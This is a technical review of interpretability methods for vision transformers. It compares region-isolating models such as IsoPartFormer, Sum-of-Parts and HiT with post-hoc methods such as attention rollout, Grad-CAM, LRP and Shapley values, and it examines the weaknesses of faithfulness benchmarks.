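They also built the model up one component at a time, using ViT-g on birds. "Faithfulness" measures how closely the claimed effects of removal match the actual effects. The last column gives accuracy on the quarter of images whose separate parts were most ambiguous.

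| Model | Accuracy (%) | Conflation (%) | Faithfulness | Ambiguous images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder, full attention | 89.9 | 8.2 | 0.53 | 68.0 |
| + isolation | 89.2 | 0.0 | 0.85 | 65.7 |
| + smaller parts during discovery | 89.2 | 0.0 | 0.85 | 65.4 |
| + pairs | 90.0 | 0.0 | 0.85 | 68.3 |
| + fine-tuning under isolation | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 74.7 |

Isolation alone accounts for most of the gain in faithfulness. The starting model already scores 0.53, though, so its parts or its simple scoring rule must also help compared with the earlier models. (Tomczyk and colleagues give 0.90 for the complete model here and 0.94 in their main comparison, presumably because they measured it on different images or in a slightly different way.)

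Pairs recover the accuracy lost when each region is encoded alone, and they help most on ambiguous images. Fine-tuning with full attention would have raised accuracy further, to 92.6%, but it would also have raised conflation to 20.4% and lowered faithfulness to 0.31. Training a transformer for accuracy can therefore make its part-based explanations worse, even when the parts stay the same.

Encoding regions alone can reduce performance much more on other tasks. Aniraj and colleagues trained a two-stage model that finds parts in the whole image and then predicts attributes from each part alone. Its mean average precision was close to that of a single-stage model on birds (34.2 versus 34.7) but much lower on faces (63.5 versus 72.0). Its AUC on chest X-rays was also lower (81.0 versus 87.6), and it ran at less than half the speed.

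Adding the logits of both stages gave better results than the single-stage model on all three datasets, and Aniraj and colleagues conclude that users don't have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. But the combined prediction again depends on features that mix the whole image, so the isolated parts explain only one of the two sets of logits. The comparison is also uneven, because the second stage has an encoder trained for the task while the single-stage model's encoder stays frozen.

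### Sum-of-Parts models

*Sum-of-Parts*, by You, Qu and colleagues (2023), also encodes regions separately, but it chooses different groups of patches for each image. An attention module selects up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the patches. A frozen classifier then processes the image once per group, with all other patches masked, and the logit is a weighted sum of the results.

You and colleagues give a theoretical reason for using groups. Suppose a score is 1 if an image contains both a long beak and long legs, and 0 otherwise. If an explanation assigns *a* to the beak and *b* to the legs, its errors for the beak alone, the legs alone and both together add up to

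$$|0-a|+|0-b|+|1-a-b|\ \ge\ 1,$$

whatever *a* and *b* are. A single group containing both features gives no error at all. You and colleagues prove lower bounds of this kind for larger combinations of features and find that they grow rapidly with the number of features. IsoPartFormer's pairs serve the same purpose, but only for combinations of two parts.

On ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with object outlines, Sum-of-Parts is much less accurate than the ordinary transformer inside it. Its error rate is 26.7%, compared with 9.7% for the transformer and 50.1% for BagNet.

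Sum-of-Parts shows little leakage in the isolation audit. Its accuracy on birds falls only from 80.5% to 75.5% without retraining and rises to 87.9% with retraining, and conflation is 1.7%. But the rank correlation between its claimed contributions and the effects of removing groups is 0.04. A likely explanation is that the groups can overlap and the model recomputes the groups and their weights for the altered image. Encoding regions separately is therefore not enough to make contributions predict the effects of removal.

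### Does it matter how the model finds the parts?

IsoPartFormer uses the whole image to outline each part, so some information from outside a part could reach its term through the outline. This kind of leak can be serious in feature selection, where *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that a selector trained together with a predictor can encode the answer in its choice of a single feature.

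Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) give a simple example of leakage in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*. The task is to add two independent numbers, each 0 or 1. If both are 1, the selector shows only the first number. If exactly one is 1, it shows only the second, and if both are 0, it shows neither. A predictor that uses this code always gets the sum right, although it never receives more than one number. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids leakage only if its choice depends only on the features it selects.

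IsoPartFormer doesn't meet this condition, but it has less room for such a code because its six parts together cover the whole object, so the outlines decide only how to group the patches. The classifier's loss also doesn't train the outlines, although part discovery has its own training objective that uses class labels.

Pixels outside a part can also affect its term through the area weights. If a heron stretches its neck, the head becomes a smaller share of the bird and the head's term shrinks, even if the head's pixels stay the same. IsoPartFormer is therefore region-faithful only once the parts and their weights are fixed.

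The pixel tests suggest that outlines alone carry little evidence, since a part filled with the average colour keeps its outline but only 5.9% of its evidence. You et al. tested their own model more directly by training a network to predict the class from only the shapes of the groups. Its accuracy was 0.10%, no better than chance, compared with up to 13.4% for regions chosen by some post-hoc methods. The same test would show how much IsoPartFormer's outlines reveal about the class.

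This dependence is a minor problem for someone who wants to know which pixels supplied the evidence. It matters more for predicting the effect of an edit, because changing one part could move the boundaries of others. The dependence may also be hard to avoid. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) argues that models often need context to find an object, even when that context should not influence its class.

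### Comparison with HiT

The Hindered Transformer (HiT) loses more accuracy than IsoPartFormer, trailing DeiT III by 5.9 points on birds at the base size. The two losses aren't directly comparable, because Tomczyk and colleagues tested IsoPartFormer by comparing one model with and without isolation, whereas HiT and DeiT III also differ in patch size and training.

Isolation should reduce accuracy less in IsoPartFormer than in HiT, for several reasons. IsoPartFormer's regions are larger. If a bird fills half of the cropped image, an average part covers about 8% of the crop, while HiT's largest tokens each cover 2% of the image. Patches within a part can exchange information in every layer, whereas HiT only averages neighbouring tokens twice. IsoPartFormer's DINOv2 encoder was pretrained on a large collection of images, while HiT learned from ImageNet alone. IsoPartFormer also uses pairs, which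 restore some interaction between parts, and HiT has none.

The tasks also differ. IsoPartFormer receives cropped objects, and a single part is often enough to tell similar birds apart. On PASCAL VOC, which has more general classes, it scores 93.6%, compared with 96.8% for the original model of Zhu and colleagues. Tomczyk and colleagues suggest that background explains some of the gaps on general objects. Encoding square blocks with the same DINOv2 model would show how much of the advantage comes from using larger, meaningful parts.

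Tomczyk and colleagues list HiT among the models that avoid leakage by construction, but they did not audit it. It would fail by their own definition of leakage, because its softmax weights depend on the whole image.

HiT's equations show how it would fail. Without pooling, a region's values stay the same in isolation, but its attention weights must now add up to one. Take a single head in the first layer, where the query is fixed. If a region originally had a total weight of *A*, its contribution becomes

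$$\sum_{j\in R}\frac{a_j}{A}\,v_j=\frac{1}{A}\sum_{j\in R}a_j v_j.$$

A region that receives a quarter of the attention and contributes 0.5 would contribute 2.0 in isolation, because it would then receive all the attention. For an image made of four such regions, comparing the contributions before and after isolation would give a conflation of 300%, even though no region's value contains information from another. Painting over the other regions instead of removing them would give zero conflation in this layer, as long as the painted patches kept the originals' matching scores.

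An audit of HiT should therefore test its values separately from its contributions. In the version without pooling, the values would show no conflation, and any change in the contributions would come from the attention weights. In the standard version, this holds only for regions made up of whole 32-pixel blocks, because smaller regions share tokens with their neighbours.

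## How exactly can a standard transformer be explained after training?

All the designs so far require building a new network or retraining an old one. For an ordinary vision transformer, several methods can divide the logit exactly or almost exactly after training, but each has a limitation. Some assign part of the logit to no patch, some hold the attention weights fixed, and Shapley values need thousands of runs on altered images. The scores from attention rollout and Grad-CAM, two of the most popular methods, don't add up to the logit.

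### Direct contributions

The closest match to the double sum of the Hindered Transformer (HiT) is the decomposition of CLIP by Gandelsman and colleagues. CLIP has no fixed list of classes. It compares an image's vector with the vectors of captions such as "An image of a heron", so a caption's vector *t* takes the place of the class vector. The contribution of token *j* is

$$C_t(j)=\sum_{l=1}^{L} t\cdot P\,u_j^{l},$$

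where *P* is the linear map from the class token to the space that images and captions share. CLIP also divides the result by the lengths of the two vectors, which rescales every contribution by the same factor.

Unlike HiT's sum, this one includes terms that belong to no patch, namely the MLP terms and the class token's attention to itself. Replacing both with their averages over many images lowered the accuracy of the smallest CLIP model from 70.2% to 67.3%, so most of the information that separates the classes is in the terms at patch positions.

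But attention has already mixed the tokens at these positions. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) state that a token in such a sum is an input to one attention layer, not a piece of the image.

The maps nevertheless fit objects well. Gandelsman and colleagues used them to label pixels as object or background in 4,276 ImageNet images, and 75.2% of the labels were correct, compared with 70.3% for Grad-CAM and 60.6% for rollout. They first subtracted the average map over all ImageNet classes, which removes whatever a position adds to every class. By contrast, Schaffer and colleagues got inverted maps when they decoded CLIP's patch tokens. A direct contribution measures what a token adds to the class token, which can differ greatly from the result of applying the classifier to the token itself.

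Summing the same terms over positions instead gives the contribution of each attention head. Some heads in CLIP respond mainly to one property, such as colour, the number of objects or the place where a photograph was taken. Gandelsman and colleagues used this to correct a known error in the Waterbirds dataset, where CLIP often classifies birds by their background even though some water birds appear on land and some land birds on water. Replacing the outputs of heads that specialise in places with their average values raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 47.7% to 72.9% in one model. Doing the same to five random sets of ten heads gave 57.7% at best. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) uses the decomposition to find and correct biased heads, and *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) extends it to single neurons in a convolutional version of CLIP.

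All these sums count only what a component adds directly to the output. Balasubramanian and colleagues wrote a program that finds such terms automatically by working backwards through a network's calculations until it reaches a nonlinear step. It handles DeiT and several transformers with other forms of attention. In principle it could also compute the effect of one component through another, but they left this for later work. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt studied one such indirect effect in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, which examines what MLP neurons contribute through later attention layers.

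The sum can also be a poor guide to the effect of removing a layer. When Balasubramanian and colleagues averaged out CLIP's layers, starting from the last, its accuracy soon fell to zero. In DeiT and other models trained on ImageNet, accuracy reached zero only after they had averaged out more than half the layers, which suggests that many layers carry the same evidence.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout tries to account for the mixing that direct contributions ignore. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the attention weights over the heads of each layer, mix them half and half with the identity matrix *I* to represent the residual connection, and multiply the results:

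$$\hat A^{l}=\tfrac12\,\bar A^{l}+\tfrac12\,I,\qquad R=\hat A^{L}\,\hat A^{L-1}\cdots\hat A^{1}.$$

The class token's row of *R* is the explanation.

Suppose a two-layer network processes an image with one patch of beak and one of reeds. In the second layer, the class token has an attention weight of 0.2 on the beak and 0.8 on the reeds. In the first layer, though, the reeds token received a good deal of information from the beak. The table shows the rows of the attention matrices after mixing with the identity matrix.

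| | Class token | Beak | Reeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, row of the class token | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Layer 1, row of the beak | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1, row of the reeds | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, row of the class token | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Rollout | 0.25 | 0.365 | 0.385 |

Three paths lead from the beak to the final class token. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the results gives 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.365. The beak and the reeds end up with almost equal scores, although the last layer's attention weight was four times as large for the reeds.

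Attention rollout's scores always add up to one, whatever the logit is. Rollout leaves out the value vectors, the MLPs and the classifier, so its maps don't depend on the class and can't show evidence against one. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information on, not of how the tokens change.

Abnar and Zuidema themselves warned about these simplifications. They compared each method's scores with the effect of blanking out each word in a small language model that predicts whether a verb is singular or plural. The rank correlation was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention. In a sentiment classifier, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and rollout's correlation was only 0.13. Their alternative, attention flow, treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and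 computes the largest possible flow from each input. It did about as well as rollout in the final layer, but its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

Later methods add some of the missing information. Chefer, Gur and Wolf weighted attention by gradients in 2021. In the general form given by Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Token Transformation Matters*, the matrix for each layer is

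$$C^{l}=I+\operatorname{mean}_h\Bigl[\bigl(\nabla_{A}\,p_k\bigr)^{+}\odot A^{l,h}\Bigr].$$

Here *p*<sub>k</sub> is the probability of class *k*, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. An attention weight contributes to the map only if increasing it would make the class more probable. The map therefore depends on the class, but it can't show evidence against that class, and its entries have no fixed relation to the logit.

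Wu and colleagues object that this still treats every value vector alike. They multiply each weight by how much the layer lengthens or shortens the token and by how well the token keeps its direction. Length is relevant, as Kobayashi and colleagues found in BERT. Using direction is harder to justify, because a vector's effect on the logit depends on its angle to the class vector, not its angle to the token it came from.

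*Explaining ViTs Using Information Flow* presents InFlow, which combines matrices of this kind with the patch embeddings. It has separate rules for components in series, paths that split and paths that join. InFlow beat six other methods by up to 18% on insertion, deletion and two related tests, but it too approximates the flow of information and doesn't divide the logit among the patches.

### Grad-CAM

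Grad-CAM is exact for some convolutional networks, up to its last step. It takes a layer's feature maps, *A*<sup>m</sup>, where *m* numbers the channels, and gives each channel a weight equal to the average gradient of the class score *y* over the *n* positions:

$$\alpha_m=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_i^m},\qquad \text{map}_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_m\alpha_m A_i^m\Bigr).$$

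If the network ends by averaging over positions and applying a linear classifier, each channel's gradient is the same at every position. The map before the ReLU is then the class activation map of Zhou and colleagues, which sums to the logit minus its bias. The ReLU discards the negative contributions.

In a vision transformer the gradient differs from position to position, so one averaged weight per channel no longer gives an exact sum. It is also unclear which vectors should serve as feature maps. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six candidates in each block, including the attention weights, the heads' outputs and the MLP's output. One can take the gradient at the class token or average it over the patch tokens. For a ViT-Base with 12 blocks, these choices alone give 6 × 2 × 12 = 144 maps.

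For one photograph of a terrier, some of these maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and a few looked almost inverted. Maps from the last layer could be nearly blank when the gradient came from the patch tokens, because the classifier uses only the class token.

Few papers give enough detail to identify the heatmap they show. Wall and colleagues found 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a close relative on vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only versions designed for convolutional networks, 17 cited only a software library, and 13 cited nothing. Only 26 justified their version or named the earlier adaptation they followed. The sample covers a few open-access venues, so the shares may differ elsewhere. If a paper doesn't state which layer, feature and gradient it used, readers can't reproduce its heatmap or rule out that the researchers picked the most convincing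 one.

BiCAM, which Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, propose, specifies these choices and keeps negative values. Its score for patch *j* is

$$M_j=\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\tilde a_j^{\,l,h}\,\bigl(v_j^{\,l,h}\cdot g^{\,l,h}\bigr).$$

The vector *g* is the gradient of the logit with respect to the head's output at the class token. The weights *ã* are attention weights softened by halving the matching scores before the softmax. The sum covers the last eight of 12 layers.

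BiCAM's scores are close to direct contributions. If *g* contained only the direct path to the logit and the weights were not softened, each term would be the attention weight times the value's contribution to the class, as in HiT. In an ordinary transformer, the gradient also includes effects through later layers, which may be counted again in other terms. The scores therefore mix direct and indirect effects and do not add up to a fixed total.

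### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) describes its guiding principle, conservation, which requires the scores in every layer to have the same total. For a linear layer with inputs *a*<sub>j</sub> and weights *w*<sub>ij</sub>, the basic rule divides the relevance of each output *i* in proportion to what each input contributed:

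$$R_j=\sum_i\frac{w_{ij}a_j}{\sum_{m}w_{im}a_m}\,R_i.$$

Suppose an output has a relevance of 2, and two positive inputs contributed 4 and −2 to it. The inputs then receive relevances of 4 and −2. A common variant increases positive weights by a quarter to reduce noise, so the contributions count as 5 and −2, and the inputs receive 3.33 and −1.33. Both pairs add up to 2, as conservation requires, but so would many other ways of dividing the relevance.

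Attention is harder because it multiplies a weight by a value, and both depend on the image. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats the attention weights and LayerNorm's scale as constants. As *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains, no relevance then passes through the weights, so the method needs no rule for the softmax.

If one also treats each GELU as multiplication by a fixed number, the whole network becomes linear for the given image. The basic rule then gives the same kind of sum over pixels as it does for a B-cos transformer. However, in an ordinary transformer, biases and position embeddings contribute a part of the logit that can't be attributed to any pixel, and training doesn't encourage the weights to align with the image.

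Treating the attention weights as fixed also leaves out any influence a patch has through the query or the keys. In the earlier example, the beak only steered attention towards the heron's legs, so it would get no credit for that effect.

AttnLRP, a 2024 version, is meant to include such effects. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), it assigns half the relevance of each product to the value and half to the attention weight, then passes the second half through the softmax to the queries and keys. The softmax step doesn't conserve total relevance. For example, if all matching scores are zero, the softmax still produces equal positive weights, but the scores can't receive any of the relevance assigned to those weights.

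Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, found that AttnLRP's treatment of attention kept 0.29 of the relevance, while holding the attention weights fixed kept 0.82. On an ordinary ViT-Base, however, AttnLRP's treatment located objects better.

Normalisation can reduce the total relevance to zero. Doubling a token leaves the output of LayerNorm unchanged, and for any function with this property, the inputs multiplied by their gradients add up to zero. Many programs compute relevance this way, so if one normalisation layer lacks its special rule, the scores behind it add up to zero without an error message. Nishankar and colleagues saw relevance vanish or grow several times too large in five transformers that use windows or several resolutions. The maps still passed localisation tests, since a map that adds up to zero can peak on the object.

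HiLRP sorts a network's operations into four types: linear maps, products of two quantities that depend on the image, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements. Each type has one rule, so a new architecture made from these operations needs no new derivation. HiLRP keeps the attention weights fixed, and its conservation is exact except for the biases and a small constant that prevents division by zero.

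GradSkip, which Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, present as relevance propagation, is closer to a refined rollout. It passes scores back through

$$R^{l-1}=\beta^{l}\,(W^{l})^{\top}R^{l}+(1-\beta^{l})\,R^{l}.$$

The matrix *W* combines attention weights, gradients and token lengths, and gives more weight to heads that affect the prediction and concentrate on few tokens. *β* replaces the fixed weight of one half in rollout and depends on how much each path seems to matter for the image. Each row of *W* sums to one, so the scores always add up to one rather than to the logit. All scores are positive, so GradSkip can't show evidence against a class either.

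The published formulas compute the starting scores from gradients at the last layer's patch tokens. If "last layer" means the output of the last block, these gradients are zero in a model that classifies from its class token, as Wall and colleagues' blank maps illustrate.

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) uses AttnLRP more narrowly, to trace a single token back to the pixels that shaped it. The same step could show where the evidence in the tokens of a direct decomposition came from, though it would add AttnLRP's approximations to an otherwise exact sum.

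### Shapley values

Shapley values, which Javed and colleagues used as a reference for their pathology models, give an exact sum without fixing anything inside the network. For *N* patches, the average runs over *N*! orders:

$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\Bigl[f\bigl(S_j^{\pi}\cup\{j\}\bigr)-f\bigl(S_j^{\pi}\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here *S*<sub>j</sub><sup>π</sup> is the set of patches that come before *j* in the order π, and *f* is the logit when only the given patches are visible. The values always add up to the logit of the full image minus the logit of an empty one.

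The earlier example with values of 2, 1 and 1 and a final output of 1.5 shows why. If the patches are added in the order first, second, third, the output rises from 0 to 2.0, then falls to 1.67 and 1.5, so the effects are 2.0, −0.33 and −0.17. In the order second, first, third, the second patch adds 1.0, the first adds 0.67 and the third subtracts 0.17. In any order, the output starts at 0 with no patches and ends at 1.5 with all three, so the effects always add up to 1.5.

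For the same reason, averaging over a random sample of orders keeps the total exact, and only the individual values contain errors. With 196 patches and 64 orders, this takes about 12,500 runs of the model for one class score. Nishankar and colleagues reduced the number of runs by using larger image segments, but still computed these values for only 50 images.

As with removing a single patch, the result depends on whether one paints over the hidden patches or leaves out their tokens, although the total is exact either way. Many of the sampled images are also mostly blank, and a standard transformer may respond oddly to them.

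ViT-Shapley avoids the repeated runs by training a second network to predict the Shapley values. Su and Luo report a training time of 19 hours for a dataset with ten classes, and they left the method out of their ImageNet comparison because it couldn't scale to 1,000 classes. The predictions are estimates, so the guarantee for true Shapley values doesn't limit their error for a particular patch.

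### Which post-hoc method does best?

In recent comparisons, methods that conserve the logit do not score better than those that don't. Buratti and colleagues tested 11 methods on an ordinary ViT-Base with 5,000 ImageNet images. The table shows eight of them. In the pointing game, a method succeeds if its highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. The last column gives the number of operations, in billions, needed to compute one map.

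| Method | Insertion − deletion | Pointing game | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 0.45 | 0.868 | 69 |
| MUTEX (masks built from attention) | 0.43 | 0.861 | 1,003 |
| Input sampling (Englebert) | 0.42 | 0.823 | 17,809 |
| Finer-CAM (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 0.37 | 0.805 | 85 |
| RISE (random masks) | 0.30 | 0.753 | 140,927 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.768 | 378 |
| AttnLRP | 0.29 | 0.484 | 67 |
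| LRP with fixed attention weights | 0.26 | 0.582 | 67 |

LRP with fixed attention weights, the method in the table designed most directly to conserve the logit, has the lowest insertion − deletion score. That test uses only the order of the patches, so it doesn't measure whether their contributions add up to the logit. GradSkip's lead also depends on tuning, although the competing methods were tuned too. Buratti and colleagues chose its two settings using images from the ImageNet validation set, which is also where the test images came from. Without the threshold that removes weak heads, GradSkip's score falls to 0.37, below MUTEX and input sampling.

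Su and Luo compared BiCAM with three other methods on the same kind of model. Their removal test takes away patches in two orders, least important first and most important first, and subtracts the second result from the first. Overlap measures how well the thresholded map matches the labelled object.

| Method | Removal, ImageNet | Removal, VOC | Removal, COCO | Overlap, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
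| Rollout | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| AG-CAM (attention and gradients) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| BiCAM | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

Rollout does worst in the removal tests, by a wide margin on VOC and COCO. Su and Luo used images from those two datasets that show at least two classes, which puts Rollout at a clear disadvantage because its maps ignore the class. BiCAM's lead over AG-CAM is small on ImageNet, where AG-CAM labels more pixels correctly (73% against 63%) because BiCAM's maps spread well beyond the object.

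On VOC, BiCAM's overlap was 0.11 with the model's real attention weights and 0.37 with the softened ones. Softening them further lowered the overlap to 0.21 but raised the removal score from 0.46 to 0.49. A map can therefore do better on both kinds of test when it uses weights that the model didn't use, so a high score isn't evidence that the map describes the model's calculation.

The ranking of the methods also changes between studies. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, used photographs of Mexican buildings and compared the maps with records of where people looked. Subtracting each method's deletion score from its insertion score gives 0.50 for rollout, 0.41 for Grad-CAM and 0.24 for AttnLRP. Rollout's maps also correlated slightly better with human gaze than Grad-CAM's did (0.41 against 0.39). The researchers' own method, which filters rollout's maps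 and adds gradients, came first on both measures, with a score difference of 0.60 and a gaze correlation of 0.49. In the other comparisons here, the researchers' own methods also came first.

Some of the tests used to evaluate explanations are also weak. Nishankar and colleagues found that a bright spot fixed in the centre of every image gets almost the highest possible score in the pointing game when objects are large and central. They also tested Faithfulness Correlation, a common measure that masks parts of an image and compares the change in output with the importance the explanation assigned to those parts. It couldn't distinguish between methods on modern transformers, because masking a region often hardly changed the prediction.

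## Are built-in explanations more faithful than post-hoc ones?

Some built-in explanations are more faithful than good post-hoc ones, but others are much worse. In independent benchmarks, BagNet's maps do best overall, B-cos maps score close to the best post-hoc methods, and ProtoPNet's explanations score very poorly. These benchmarks don't include the Hindered Transformer (HiT), so the evidence about its maps comes from experiments by Jeanneret and colleagues, which favour HiT.

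*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the image regions that substantially influence the model's output and no others. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, point out that the "Faithful Vision Transformers" they re-examined meet a narrower definition, which mainly requires stability, meaning that small changes to the image hardly change the map or the prediction. A map that is wrong in the same way every time could meet this requirement.

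### Insertion and deletion

The insertion and deletion tests, used earlier for SAP-ViT, restore or remove image regions in order of claimed importance, filling missing regions with blank or blurred pixels. After each step, the researcher records the probability of the class that the model predicted for the original image. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities. This area should be high for insertion and low for deletion. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both tests, using a blurred image for insertion and zeros for deletion. Jeanneret and colleagues ran each test with both kinds of filling.

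They also proposed a normalised score for comparing models, because one model may give higher probabilities than another for reasons that have nothing to do with the map. They average the curves over all test images and rescale the result so that its lowest point is 0 and its highest is 1:

$$\text{nAUC}=\frac{\text{AUC}-p_{\min}}{p_{\max}-p_{\min}}.$$

Suppose model A chooses between "heron" and "stork". As we restore a picture of a heron one quarter at a time, the logit for "heron" minus the logit for "stork" rises from −2 to 0, 1, 2 and then 3. Model B is identical except that it doubles every logit, which makes it more confident but changes none of its predictions.

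| Share of image restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area | Normalised area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, probability of "heron" | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Model B, probability of "heron" | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The same map scores higher on model B even after normalisation, because rescaling corrects for shifts and stretches in the curve, but a change in confidence also bends it.

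### Different maps of the same model

This problem disappears when every map explains the same model. Jeanneret and colleagues computed Grad-CAM and rollout maps for HiT and compared them with HiT's own contributions. The table shows insertion scores with zero-filled images.

| Dataset | HiT's own map | Grad-CAM | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Dogs | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
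| Cars | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Aircraft | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Pets | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet, no pooling | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Dogs, no pooling | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Cars, no pooling | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

HiT's own map scores highest in every row. It also does best on deletion, where lower is better. On cars, for example, it scores 0.09, compared with 0.13 for Grad-CAM and 0.16 for rollout. The lead is smaller with blurred images. Insertion on ImageNet is 0.58 for HiT's map and 0.53 for Grad-CAM, and on pets the two are equal at 0.60.

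The gap widens without pooling, mostly because Grad-CAM gets worse. On dog images, HiT's own score stays at 0.64 while Grad-CAM's falls from 0.60 to 0.40. Jeanneret and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM does fairly well on the standard HiT because it uses the last layer's tokens, which contribute the most on every dataset except ImageNet. Without pooling, the last three layers contribute about equally, so a map of only the last layer probably misses more.

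Rollout is a weak baseline here. It traces how attention mixes information between patches, but HiT's patches don't attend to one another, so the researchers adapted it to use the class token's average attention. Its low scores show that attention weights alone explain HiT poorly, but they provide little evidence about post-hoc methods in general.

The comparison also leaves out the methods that have done best on ordinary transformers, such as input sampling. Including a strong post-hoc method can change the result, as Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) found in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, which tested four networks that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. They expected an explanation to be more faithful if it is based on the operations the model uses. When deleted pixels were set to zero, rollout on a small vision transformer had a deletion score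 of 0.21, much better than the 0.43 to 0.53 for Grad-CAM on the other three networks. But RISE, which treats the model as a black box and tests it on randomly masked images, scored about 0.1 on all four.

RISE may have an advantage in such a test because it also works by masking. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) reports a similar pattern for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from masked inputs. KernelSHAP did best on a benchmark that used the same kind of deletion as the method, and less well on benchmarks that changed images in other ways.

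### Maps of different models

Jeanneret and colleagues also compared HiT with other models, using normalised scores and blurred images. HiT did better than DeiT-Base, B-cos and A-ViT on ImageNet, and better than the other models they tested on birds, including ProtoPFormer. HiT without pooling did better still. Its insertion curve falls slightly at the end, when the patches that count against the class are restored, which suggests that the negative contributions also carry useful information.

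The competing models' maps varied in quality, however. DeiT's maps came from rollout and Grad-CAM. A-ViT's map showed the layer at which the model discarded each token, with random noise added to break ties that would otherwise favour the top left corner. ProtoPFormer's map was the rollout it uses to filter tokens, which leaves out its comparisons with prototypes. Of these models, only B-cos had a map that was an exact sum of contributions, so the comparison with B-cos is the most informative about built-in explanations.

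HiT may also score well because it responds more simply to masking, whichever map is used. Masking a patch in HiT without pooling changes only the other patches' attention weights, whereas in DeiT it also changes their tokens. For DeiT, even a map that perfectly ranks the effects of removing single patches may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of removing a hundred.

This simplicity could be a real benefit of HiT, since a model that a simple map describes well is easier to explain. But it would be a property of the model and wouldn't show that built-in maps are better than post-hoc ones. Applying the same black-box method to both models would help separate the effect of the model from that of the explanation method. In the wafer experiment, using RISE nearly removed the differences between networks, and Jia and colleagues concluded that the explanation methods had caused them. Jeanneret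 and colleagues report no such test for HiT and DeiT. SAP-ViT's comparison with post-hoc methods has the same weakness.

### Random weights and the centre of the map

Some maps look convincing although they have little to do with what the model learned. An edge detector, for example, outlines a bird without using the classifier. To check whether HiT's maps had this problem, Jeanneret and colleagues replaced its learned weights with random ones, starting with the final classifier and working back through the layers. The maps changed greatly, and their correlation with the originals fell below 0.5 after the first step and then levelled off.

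HiT's maps therefore depend on its learned weights, as expected given that every contribution is a dot product with a class vector from the classifier. The test can detect a map that ignores the classifier, such as rollout's, but it can't show that the learned weights lead to the right ranking of patches.

The researchers also found that the centre of mass of HiT's map lay inside the box around the bird in 93.4% of test images. They take this as strong support for their observation that HiT focuses on parts of the object, even when its prediction is wrong. But they give no baseline. A uniform map has its centre of mass in the middle of the image, which is inside the box whenever the bird covers the middle. A bright ring around a centred bird also has its centre of mass inside the box, although none of its brightness falls on the bird.

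### Masked images are unlike training images

A predicted probability may drop after masking because of the mask's appearance rather than the missing evidence. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out pixels shifts predictions towards unrelated classes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces an example in which a ResNet-50 mistakes a partly masked flatworm for a crossword puzzle, while a small vision transformer keeps its original prediction or chooses a class that fits what is still visible. Two models can therefore react differently to the same masks for reasons unrelated to their explanation maps.

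The way masked pixels are filled can also determine which explanation scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 post-hoc methods on the same ResNet-50 and changed only the fill. The deletion ranking changed considerably, and results on a vision transformer were similarly unstable. Insertion rankings were steadier, but 80% of the insertion score accumulated while the images were still far from anything in the training data. In the wafer experiment, replacing zeros with blurring reversed the ranking of the networks.

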